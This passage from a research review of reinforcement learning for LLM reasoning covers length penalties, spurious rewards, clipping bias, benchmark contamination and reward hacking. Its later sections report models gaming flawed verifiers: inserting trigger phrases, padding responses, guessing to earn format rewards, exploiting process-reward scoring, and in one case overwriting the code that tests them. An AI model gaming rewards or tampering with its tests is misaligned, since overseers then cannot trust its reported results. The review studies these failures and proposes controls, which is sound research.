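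This is the best evidence that a length term can improve mathematical accuracy, but the improvement depended on the model and the test. On Qwen3-1.7B, training without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalized run. On AIME 2025, a harder test, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 13.3% to 21.5% on the 4B model. Choosing the best of several penalty strengths also gives the penalized runs an advantage over a single run without a penalty.

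Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem to see why longer responses sometimes did worse. As responses got longer, the model's most common answer was right on more problems, but individual responses differed from it more often. A length penalty may therefore help a user who takes one answer and hurt a user who takes a majority vote over many.

In other experiments, length penalties mainly reduced token use. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested penalties of several strengths. Weakening a strong penalty improved performance at first, but below a certain strength, further weakening made responses longer with only marginal or inconsistent gains in accuracy. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), penalizing the whole response shortened it quickly but resulted in lower accuracy than weighting the penalty by each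 step's progress. Models trained with the weighted penalty used far fewer tokens than models trained with the same outcome and step rewards but no length penalty, and their accuracy was similar or better.

In mathematics, the main reason to use a length term is to save tokens. It can halve their number with little loss of accuracy, but a badly designed one can destroy the model's ability to reason. The case for using one to stabilize training is stronger on open-ended and subjective tasks, where responses sometimes grew very long or shrank to a guess without it. Gains in accuracy seem to come from correcting a length that training had pushed too far, which can also be done without a length term. None of these experiments compared a length penalty with Ring-Zero's alternative of fine-tuning on shortened solutions and changing the loss.

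## Why random, wrong and format-only rewards can still improve a model

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a model can improve during training even when the reward does not favour good responses over bad ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO several times, each time with a different rule for which responses earned a reward of 1 instead of 0. The table shows how much accuracy on MATH-500 rose after 300 updates, from a starting score of 49.4%.

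| Reward | What earns 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect label | A particular wrong answer that the untrained model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | Winning a coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from true rewards. Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether the chance of a reward was 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001, though at different speeds. With a chance of 0, the model learned nothing because every advantage was 0.

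On AIME 2024, true rewards added 15.3 points, and the random, incorrect and format rewards added about 10 each. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, true rewards had a clear lead, and the others changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

The effect also depended on the model. The true, majority-vote, incorrect-label and format rewards clearly improved the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but random rewards were less likely to help smaller models than larger ones. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse with the random, incorrect and format rewards.

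Some of these rewards are easy to explain. A majority vote is often right, so it works as a noisy answer key. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the incorrect labels are close to the true answer, so matching them rewards solutions that are mostly sound. A response must also contain a readable final answer to match any label.

Gains from a coin-toss reward are the hardest to explain. Even when the model already solves many of the training questions, a coin toss withholds the reward from correct answers as often as it gives it. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so correct and incorrect rollouts both have an average advantage of 0. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, gives a general rule that leads to the same result. The strength of the signal is 1 minus the sum of the rates at which a verifier accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. For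 a coin toss both rates are 0.5, so the strength is 0.

A February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues reports the same main figures as the 2025 version, a gain of 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with true ones. The 2025 version left the exact mechanism to future work, but the revision attributes the effect to clipping, a part of the GRPO update.

### A low starting score

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official releases and standardized evaluations, and argue that the papers understate how well the models did before training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short summary of the experiment, subtracts about 15 points from each gain for this reason. That leaves 15 points for true rewards, 10 for incorrect labels, 5 for random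 rewards and nothing for format. These estimates are rough and rely on an earlier account of the work, whose figures differ slightly.

Shao and colleagues tested the model with Qwen's own system prompt, and they acknowledge that its score before training was very sensitive to the prompt's wording. They report in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that an irrelevant prompt, without any training, raised MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as training with the random reward did.

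*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the MATH-500 experiment. Much of the apparent gain from training only returned the base model to its score without a template, as in Liu and colleagues' tests of prompt templates.

A low baseline shows where the extra points could come from. It doesn't explain why coin tosses would move the model toward them.

### Python that nobody runs

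Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that the random reward might have strengthened. Before training, 65% of the model's MATH-500 responses contained Python code, although the model had no way of running it. It wrote the program and then made up the output, often accurately. They call this code reasoning. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. (One of their tables gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

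The format and incorrect-label rewards raised the share of responses containing code to about 90% within 15 updates. The random reward raised it more slowly, eventually to 95.6%. With true rewards, the share also rose sharply at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words.

The switch to code explains a good part of the gain, but not all of it. If 95.6% of responses used code and the accuracy of code and non-code responses stayed the same, the model would score 59.5%, a gain of 10 points. Training with the random reward produced about twice that gain. Some problems may have benefited from code more than the average suggests. Across the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from words to code. Shao and colleagues also found that the trained model repeated itself less.

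Inducing the code habit directly, by making the model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training. The same opening hurt models that were not good at using code, lowering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2% and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%.

When responses containing Python earned no reward, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect-label reward still helped as much as before on MATH-500, though less on harder tests, so it must have strengthened something besides code. One OLMo model, which used Python in 98% of its responses and did badly with it, had got worse under the plain format and incorrect-label rewards. With Python responses excluded from the reward, the model improved by 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively.

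These experiments explain how a reward without useful information could raise a score. Anything that makes a model more consistent will help if its most common way of working is also one of its best, and will do harm if that way is poor. The experiments don't explain how a random reward could make a model more consistent.

### How clipping can favour likely text

GRPO and PPO often make several updates from one batch of rollouts. To stop the model from moving too far from the version that wrote them, they clip the update. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. For a token with advantage *A*, the algorithm maximizes

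$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\right)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a common choice, a positive advantage stops pushing a token up once its probability has risen by 20%, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once its probability has fallen by 20%.

Clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. For a token that starts at a probability of 0.01, the lower limit is 0.008 and the upper limit is 0.012. For a token that starts at 0.9, the lower limit is 0.72 and the upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore blocks some decreases in the likely token's probability but no increases. If random rewards push that probability up and down equally often, it will tend to rise.

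Shao and colleagues tested this by training without clipping. In one run they disabled it in the code, and in others they arranged the batches so that the model made only one update from each set of rollouts, which keeps $\rho$ at 1 and so prevents clipping from taking effect. The random reward increased both code reasoning and accuracy with clipping on, but not in any of these runs without clipping, which lasted 650 updates. When they repeated training without clipping under different random seeds, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell by chance, so a single run that improves under random rewards is weak evidence for any mechanism.

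Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each. On average, a random reward does not favor one response over another, so an algorithm that optimizes the reward faithfully should leave accuracy unchanged. As expected, accuracy with RLOO and REBEL stayed flat under random rewards and rose under true ones. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably under random rewards. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

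They also built a much simpler test, in which the learner repeatedly chooses between two options with the same average reward. GRPO drifted toward whichever option it had been more likely to choose at the start, while REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method, did not. This strongly supports the idea that GRPO is biased toward likely choices, because neither memorized benchmarks nor hidden mathematical ability could explain the result of a two-option test.

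Oertell and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to "heuristics" such as clipping and normalization. Dividing by the standard deviation is unlikely to be responsible by itself, since random rewards give every rollout an average advantage of 0 with or without the division. Clipping is a more likely cause. Their results also show that the bias from these heuristics doesn't reliably improve a model, since the model didn't improve with both seeds.

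Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, deny that clipping explains the gains. They calculate an upper bound on the bias that clipping introduces and conclude that this bias provides no meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping mainly lowers the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different responses, so the model becomes more confident and its responses less varied. They found that lower entropy did not guarantee better performance.

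*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* also reports that entropy falls under random rewards, in many model families and not just in Qwen. This suggests that clipping has much the same effect across models, while the effect on accuracy depends on what the model becomes more confident about. The paper disagrees less with Shao and colleagues than it seems to, because in their experiments clipping also amplified a habit that happened to suit one family of models.

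### Problems the model had already seen

Wu and colleagues argue instead that Qwen's gains come from contamination, meaning that its pretraining data included the test problems. Benchmark problems often appear online with their solutions, and a model trained on them may recall an answer instead of working it out.

When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked to continue, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The next table shows the rate of exact completion on other tests.

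| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

The drop between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 strongly suggests that Qwen had seen many of the older problems, because the two competitions have the same style and only AIME 2024 predates the model.

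Wu and colleagues tested whether contamination also explains the gains from spurious rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long, randomly generated arithmetic expressions that it couldn't have seen before. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best performance the researchers had estimated for it before training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. An inverted reward, which gave 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every right one, quickly made the model worse.

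This evidence doesn't quite prove Wu and colleagues' conclusion that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, causes the gains on MATH-500. Calculating a long expression with fractions and powers is a different task from solving a competition problem, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recall of the answers can't explain. But the model stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story, so it may have memorized problem types and solution methods as well as particular answers.

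In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the model by tracking its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a piece of text, during training on incorrect labels. On MATH-500, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct answers but rose on the full text of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Yan and colleagues argue that Qwen was forming a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer, somewhat weakening its general command of language.

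They then copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, to see which layers were responsible for the improvement. Layers 18 to 20 seemed to trigger the recall, and later layers adapted to it. By amplifying or suppressing particular neurons in those layers, they could raise or lower accuracy on contaminated benchmarks while leaving general reasoning intact. Because they changed the neurons directly, this is better evidence than a correlation.

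Their method assumes part of what they set out to show. They treated every question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, though some of those answers may have changed because the model used more code or followed the prompt better. One of their two benchmarks for studying contamination was MinervaMath, where accuracy shifted a great deal under spurious rewards. But Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete the wording of almost none of the MinervaMath problems, so something other than recall must have raised its score, unless it remembered the solutions without the wording of the problems.

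Yan and colleagues accept that recall doesn't explain all of the gains. On the clean LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly under spurious rewards, and the same questions improved whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

### Gains outside Qwen

Chen and colleagues report that random rewards also help models that haven't memorized the test, which suggests that contamination isn't the only cause. They trained models from the Qwen-Math, Llama and QwQ families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and found similar gains in all three. QwQ is a reasoning model from Qwen's developers, so only Llama is an entirely separate case. Some of their models were distilled, meaning they had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. That may be one reason their Llama results look better than those of Shao and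 colleagues.

Chen and colleagues explain the gains with what they call a reward-misalignment model. A random reward does damage when it reinforces a wrong response or discourages a right one. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong responses for a random reward to reinforce, so it suffers less damage, and they argue that it is therefore more likely to improve. This fits the finding that random rewards tend to help strong models. It explains less well where an improvement comes from, because limiting damage doesn't by itself produce a gain, and random rewards don't favour correct responses on average, however many there are.

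*Mirage or Method?* (2025) also attributes odd results, such as gains from spurious rewards, to the pretrained model's existing strength at the task, as measured by pass@*k*.

### Identical rollouts, different learners

*Probe with Participation Trophies*, by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), reports the most careful test of the idea that accuracy is what counts. They used OLMo-2-7B because its developers have published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at many points in its training, so they could compare the same model at different stages. The test problems were newly generated arithmetic questions, so the model could not have memorized the answers.

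Mao and colleagues chose one checkpoint from the end of pretraining on general web text and another from shortly afterwards, after 5 billion tokens of mid-training on more selective, task-focused text. Each checkpoint generated a set of rollouts, and they gave every rollout a random reward. Both checkpoints then trained on both sets. Within a set, the two checkpoints received the same responses with the same rewards, so neither could benefit from having written better ones. They ran each combination 16 times, for 500 updates.

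| Who wrote the rollouts | Learner | Accuracy before | Mean gain in points | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining checkpoint | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training checkpoint | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

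The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set of rollouts. Both learners had the same number of wrong responses that happened to earn a reward, so that number can't explain the difference, and something about the learner itself must matter. The source of the rollouts also mattered. Both learners gained more from rollouts written by the more accurate checkpoint, and the account of Chen and colleagues may still apply to that effect.

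The best runs can make the mean gain misleading. In the second row, one of the 16 runs went from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points in the mean. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. The last row is much more convincing, because its mean gain would still be about 12 points without the best run.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens, using a slightly later checkpoint that started at 20.5%. One version kept the surrounding instruction, which asks the model to solve a mathematics problem, show its reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. In the other, the whole prompt was random tokens. They again assigned rewards at random, and ran each version with 32 seeds.

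The best run with the instruction ended at 68.5% on the real test problems, while every score recorded during training without it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The model never saw a real problem in either version of the training, so the best runs can't have improved by practising on problems. The instruction seems to have prompted the model to behave as if it were solving one, and the random updates sometimes made that behaviour more reliable. Some of the improvement may come only from laying out the reasoning and the answer properly, which is also part of the instruction.

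### Three stages of response to training

Mao and colleagues repeated the training with checkpoints from across OLMo's development and describe three stages. Early in pretraining the model is "dormant", and even true rewards barely improve it. Later it becomes "receptive", when true rewards work but random ones still have little effect. In mid-training it becomes "autodidactic", or self-teaching, and some runs with random rewards reach high accuracy. They also fine-tuned the checkpoints on worked solutions with the numbers hidden and found a similar ordering, so the pattern is probably not specific to GRPO.

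Accuracy before training did not always predict the response. Two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with true rewards. Mao and colleagues call the missing property reachability, and define it as

$$\operatorname{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}}\ \mathbb{E}_U\left[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0; U))\right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting checkpoint, *B* is the training budget, $\mathcal{A}$ is any permitted training procedure, *U* is the randomness in training, and *J* is the score on the task. Reachability is the highest average score that any permitted procedure can achieve within the budget.

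This definition uses the mean over many runs, but the three stages are based largely on best runs. A best run shows that a high score was possible from that checkpoint, but a developer can infer little from it about what to expect from one attempt.

The OLMo results rule out simple versions of the other explanations. Recall of test answers can't be the whole cause because the problems were new, and neither can the accuracy of the rollouts, because the rollouts were the same. The sudden change in mid-training also fits what Shao and colleagues suspected about Qwen, that the text a model was trained on determines which useful habits later training can strengthen. Developers choose mid-training text partly for its resemblance to the tasks they care about, so it can make a model familiar with a kind of problem without including the particular problems in the test.

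### Rewarding only the format

Unlike a random reward, a format reward consistently favours one set of responses over another. If those responses are also right more often, rewarding the format will raise accuracy for a while. Suppose that four of eight rollouts use the required format, and that three of the formatted rollouts are correct but only one of the unformatted ones is. A format reward gives the formatted rollouts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The four correct rollouts then have an average advantage of +0.5, and the four wrong ones −0.5. In this group the format reward works like a correctness reward at half strength. The benefit stops once every rollout uses the format.

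*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained several models with GRPO and rewarded only properly formatted mathematics. For the first 15 updates, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as fast as it did with a correctness reward. By then it had made about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run then plateaued, with little further change by update 100, while the run with the correctness reward kept improving.

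The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The last column is the gain from format alone as a share of the gain from correctness.

| Starting model | Before | Format only | Correctness | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 41.0% | 43.1% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 51.6% | 53.0% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 77% |
| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama) | 18.7% | 30.4% | 38.7% | 59% |
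| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.2% | 13.1% | 101% |
| Mathstral-7B (from Mistral) | 23.6% | 27.7% | 32.9% | 44% |

The share is high for all three Qwen models and lower for OctoThinker and Mathstral, where rewarding correct answers made a larger difference. DeepSeek-Math-7B solved only 1% of MATH-500 before training, and the format reward raised this to 27.4%, more than the correctness reward did. The jump probably means the model had been failing to present its answers in a form the checker could read.

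Xin and colleagues then added a length term that peaked at half the maximum response length and counted in a response's favour only if the format was right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8% when trained with both the format and length terms, compared with 53.0% when rewarded for correctness. Xin and colleagues say their method sometimes surpasses training on true answers, but the lead is fragile. More than half of it comes from AIME, where it amounts to two questions out of 30. Raising the preferred length to 60% of the maximum reduced the average to 55.4%.

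They also trained the model with clipping disabled, and it still reached 55.0%. This doesn't contradict the clipping explanation for random rewards, because format and length are real features of a response that the algorithm can reinforce.

A format-only reward can also make a model less accurate. In a small experiment on grade-school problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was rewarded only for putting its answer in tags. Over 100 updates, the share of responses that used the tags rose from 44% to 100%. Accuracy, judged by the last number in the response, fell from 22.8% to 2.5%, with most of the drop in the first 20 updates. When the reward was instead weighted 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for format, tag use rose to 84% and accuracy rose from 25.8% to 32.5%.

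Each reward was tested in a single run with only 50 test problems, so the exact figures mean little, but a fall from 22.8% to 2.5% is too large to dismiss. The reward did not distinguish a careful solution from a quick guess as long as both had tags, so the small model's training would have looked like a complete success to anyone who checked only the reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B apparently had good habits that went along with good formatting, and the smaller model did not.

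### Controls for an ablation

Accuracy can rise under a reward because of clipping, adaptation to the prompt or recall, even if the terms in that reward carried no useful information. This matters most for results that compare a model before and after training. A matched comparison with and without an auxiliary term is more trustworthy because both runs share most of these side effects.

Even a matched comparison can mislead. When every answer in a group is wrong, any auxiliary term that varies between rollouts still produces an update, even if the term is pure noise. On a model like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these extra updates could reinforce a helpful habit. The term might then appear to make hard questions learnable when the extra updates only made the model more consistent.

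A random-reward control can separate these possibilities. *Spurious Rewards*, in its 2026 conference version, recommends training with spurious rewards as a routine diagnostic, along with tests on several model families. A team could test a whole reward by replacing it with a coin toss while keeping the model, prompt, data and algorithm the same. It could test a single term by shuffling that term's scores among the rollouts in each group while leaving the correctness reward unchanged. The model would then receive the same bonuses, but they would no longer depend on the behaviour they were meant to encourage. If accuracy rises as much as it did with the unshuffled scores, the improvement did not come from rewarding that behaviour.

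One control run is not enough. If random rewards produce a large gain in one run out of 16, as they seem to have done for the mid-training checkpoint on the other model's rollouts, a team that tries three seeds has only an 18% chance of seeing it. A team that does see it could mistake a lucky result for a typical one. The mean and spread over many seeds are much more informative than the best score.

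The choice of test matters as much as the control. If a benchmark is older than the model, high scores can reflect recall. MATH-500 is a particularly poor choice for Qwen2.5, yet many papers on both sides of the dispute about auxiliary terms rely on that combination. New competitions avoid this problem but have few questions. AIME 2025 has only 30, so a gain of 4.5 points is little more than one extra correct answer. A team can generate as many problems as it likes, but they may test only a narrow skill, as the random arithmetic expressions do. Using both new competitions and generated problems is safest, after first checking whether the model can complete the text of the problems from their opening words.

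Testing a second model family can also help show whether a model learned from the reward. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments with correctness rewards, Llama-3.1-8B gained less than Qwen2.5-7B. But Llama's gain is stronger evidence of learning, because Llama showed little sign of having memorized the tests and random rewards have seldom improved it.

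## How auxiliary terms and answer checkers are exploited

Yang and colleagues and Open-Reasoner-Zero both warn that extra reward terms give a model more to exploit, and documented cases involving format, action, length and process rewards now support this. But models have also exploited correctness rewards, because the program or model that decides which answers are correct can be wrong.

### A format reward that encouraged guessing

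*FrameThinker* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames from across the video. It can then request more frames from a particular stretch, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer. An invalid request ends the attempt without a reward.

When He and colleagues added a format reward, the model soon made far fewer requests. They explain that an immediate answer is easy to format, so even a random guess reliably earns a large format reward, while a request risks a formatting error that would lose the entire reward.

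Suppose a guess is always well formatted and right 20% of the time. Requesting frames produces a well-formatted response only half the time, but those responses are right 60% of the time. If malformed responses earn nothing and the format reward is *w*, guessing earns $0.2 + w$ on average and requesting frames earns $0.5(0.6 + w)$.

| Format reward | Guessing | Requesting frames |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
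| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

Requesting frames gets more reward than guessing when only correctness counts, but guessing gets more once the format reward exceeds 0.2. The format reward also increases how often the model must format its requests well for requesting to be the better strategy, from more than a third of attempts without a format reward to more than three-quarters with a format reward of 1. A model that switches to guessing gets less practice at formatting requests, so it may never reach that level.

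He and colleagues dropped the format reward. Invalid requests still forfeited the accuracy reward, so the model kept a reason to format them properly.

The evidence is a plot of the number of actions during training with and without the format reward. Fewer actions don't always mean more guessing, because the first few frames are enough to answer some questions. Format rewards also don't always cause this failure. A guess could also earn Jin and colleagues' format reward for search agents, but that reward helped most of the base models, perhaps because it was milder.

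### Bonuses for actions and turns

He and colleagues also tried rewarding the actions directly. They gave the model a bonus of 0.2 for looking up a frame number at least once, whether or not its answer was right. Its reasoning broke down into phrases such as "I need to first", and it looked up the same frame several times before answering. The repeated lookups earned no extra bonus, but GRPO may have reinforced them anyway, because it gives the same advantage to every token in a response.

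Giving the bonus only for correct answers stopped the collapse, but some correct responses still contained pointless actions. For example, the model's reasoning might select one part of the video while its action requested another, and the response would still receive the bonus if the answer was right. He and colleagues added a rule-based check that gave no reward to responses with repeated requests or with actions that contradicted the reasoning. With these safeguards, giving the bonus only for frame lookups produced the best accuracy of the weightings they compared.

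Restricting a bonus to correct answers did not prevent collapse when the reward added 0.2 for each extra turn, up to 0.6. When wrong answers were also eligible, the average number of turns rose above three and then collapsed around step 270. When only correct answers were eligible, training collapsed around step 170. The restriction may not have helped because the turn bonus alone determines the update when every rollout for a question is correct.

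### Padding to reach a target length

Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), in *Chart-RVR*, trained small vision-language models to answer questions about charts. One part of the reward gave a score of 1 to any response between 150 and 400 tokens long, regardless of its content. Some models padded their responses with blank lines or repeated the same reasoning step. This could make training collapse suddenly and never recover. In Ring-Zero's run with the loose format rule, garbage at the end of a response did not affect the reward, whereas Chart-RVR's length term rewarded the padding.

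Sinha and colleagues saw this padding mostly in smaller models that did not reliably write out their reasoning and were suddenly rewarded for writing much more. They added a half reward at 100 tokens so that length would grow gradually, and withheld the length reward from responses with more than five line breaks in a row. The line-break rule does not address repeated steps. They don't report how often either kind of padding occurred before or after the changes.

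### Gaming a process reward

A process reward can be exploited even though it is supposed to judge the reasoning and so seems harder to satisfy with filler. The judge is usually another model, and the way its scores are combined can create a loophole. According to Yang and colleagues, Cheng and others identified adding up the step scores as a main cause of hacking, and reduced the problem by using the lowest future score instead.

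For example, suppose a correct solution has four steps that each score 0.9, and a wrong solution has nine harmless steps that also score 0.9 and one fatal step that scores 0.1.

| Solution | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, four steps | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, ten steps | 8.2 | 0.1 |

Adding the scores rewards the wrong solution more than twice as much, because every harmless step increases the total. Taking the lowest score removes the benefit of padding, but a single harmless sentence that solves nothing could still score 0.9.

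The scoring model can also respond to the wording of a step instead of its logic. Gupta and Joshi report that when Tiwari and others trained a model with GRPO against a process reward model and then rephrased the trained model's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. When Agrawal, Liu and Huang used a process reward model to score whole responses, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

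Agrawal and his co-authors avoided this hacking by consulting the process reward model only when every rollout failed. An outcome reward provides no learning signal in those cases, so the process reward helps there and cannot override correctness when any rollout succeeds.

The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that process reward models are often better than outcome reward models at choosing among finished solutions. Their advantage is less clear during reinforcement learning, where they may suffer severe hacking. Training gives the model thousands of chances to adapt to the scorer's mistakes, which it doesn't get when the scorer only chooses among finished solutions.

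### Correct labels with almost no explanation

Rewarding only correctness can also produce unwanted behaviour. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether content violated a policy. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the reward depended only on the final label. During training, explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, with some responses giving almost no reasoning before "true" or "false", and performance soon stopped improving.

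They call this reward hacking. The description fits if moderators need to know why the model flagged a post, because the model stopped giving its reasons and lost no reward by doing so. If they need only the label, a short response that is equally accurate just uses less compute. A perfect answer checker would not have prevented this, because the model didn't have to exploit any checker errors to do it.

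The shorter explanations also made the number of factual errors per response misleading. It fell mainly because the responses contained fewer factual statements. If one statement in ten is wrong, an explanation with ten statements contains one error on average and one with two statements contains 0.2, even though each statement is just as likely to be wrong.

The team added rewards for reasoning quality, format and length, and reports that the combined reward substantially improved faithfulness and performance. Here, the auxiliary terms helped where the correctness reward alone had fallen short.

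### Random errors and systematic errors

A verifier can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of these errors and concluded that the most important factor is whether the model can learn to cause them.

Suppose two verifiers each accept 1% of wrong answers at the start of training. The first does so at random, so nothing the model writes can raise that rate. The second accepts any wrong answer that contains a particular phrase, and 1% of wrong answers contain it. Each time the phrase earns a reward, training makes it more common. If the model eventually uses it in every response, the verifier will accept every wrong answer.

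In GRPO, even a rare checker error can strongly affect training, because a wrong answer gets a large advantage if it is the only one in its group that the checker accepts. If the error is systematic, successive updates keep reinforcing the same phrase, whereas random errors push them in different directions.

Models can therefore tolerate a surprising amount of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and others in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. However, MATH-500 favors Qwen, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed.

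Models can also adapt to systematic false negatives. When a verifier wrongly rejected English responses, a model learned to answer in Chinese. The model was not rewarded for wrong answers, but the developers may still have wanted English.

The risk depends on the verifier. Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly fail by rejecting correct answers in unexpected forms. In one set of tests, at least 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86–93% of all correct answers on average. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, while a language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of them. This supports using a rule-based checker for mathematics when a reference answer is available.

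A checker that accepts some wrong answers can still be hard to exploit. One checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. To exploit this, a model would still have to get within one of the right answer, which usually requires doing most of the problem.

### Training runs in which models found the flaw

Several experiments have tracked what happens when a model trains against a flawed verifier. The table shows results that Gupta and Joshi collected.

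| Flaw | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong arithmetic answers with the keyword "python" | Accuracy of 0.6%, against 85.6% with a sound verifier |
| Accepts wrong arithmetic answers that open with "Certainly" | Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% |
| A judge approves phrases that merely introduce reasoning | 94% of responses became "Thought Process:" |
| A yes-or-no judge approves empty responses | 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses |
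| The model can overwrite the program that tests its code | Phi-4-mini cheated in 99.9% of responses and solved 1.2% of problems |
| Unit tests miss some programming errors | Training reward rose by 8.4 points, with almost no change in accuracy on other problems |

The two arithmetic results come from Egashira and others, who deliberately put the flaws into the verifier. They found that the damage depended on the product of how often the starting model used the trigger and how much more reward it earned when it did. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the extra reward was too small.

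This also suggests why hard tasks are riskier. If a trigger always works, its average advantage over an honest attempt is roughly 1 minus the model's success rate. Cheating therefore gains about 0.1 for a model that succeeds 90% of the time and 0.98 for one that succeeds 2% of the time. Wu and Tang, who ran the Phi-4-mini experiment, also found that hacking succeeded most readily when legitimate rewards were scarce. Their model's first attempts to cheat failed, and it stopped trying for a while before it tried again and succeeded.

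The unit tests in the last row accepted wrong programs throughout 800 training steps, but these mistakes did not become more common. An inaccurate verifier therefore doesn't always lead to hacking. The model also has to produce the accepted mistakes often enough for training to reinforce them.

Khalifa and others measured how often models discover such flaws for themselves, using a task that let the model overwrite its own tests. Only two of eight models learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Whether a correctness reward is safe can therefore depend on what the model learned earlier.

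Occasional checks by a reliable verifier reduced the damage. In the arithmetic experiments, checks at every tenth step turned some permanent plateaus into delays. Preventing a collapse required checks at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

### Why stronger models may find more errors

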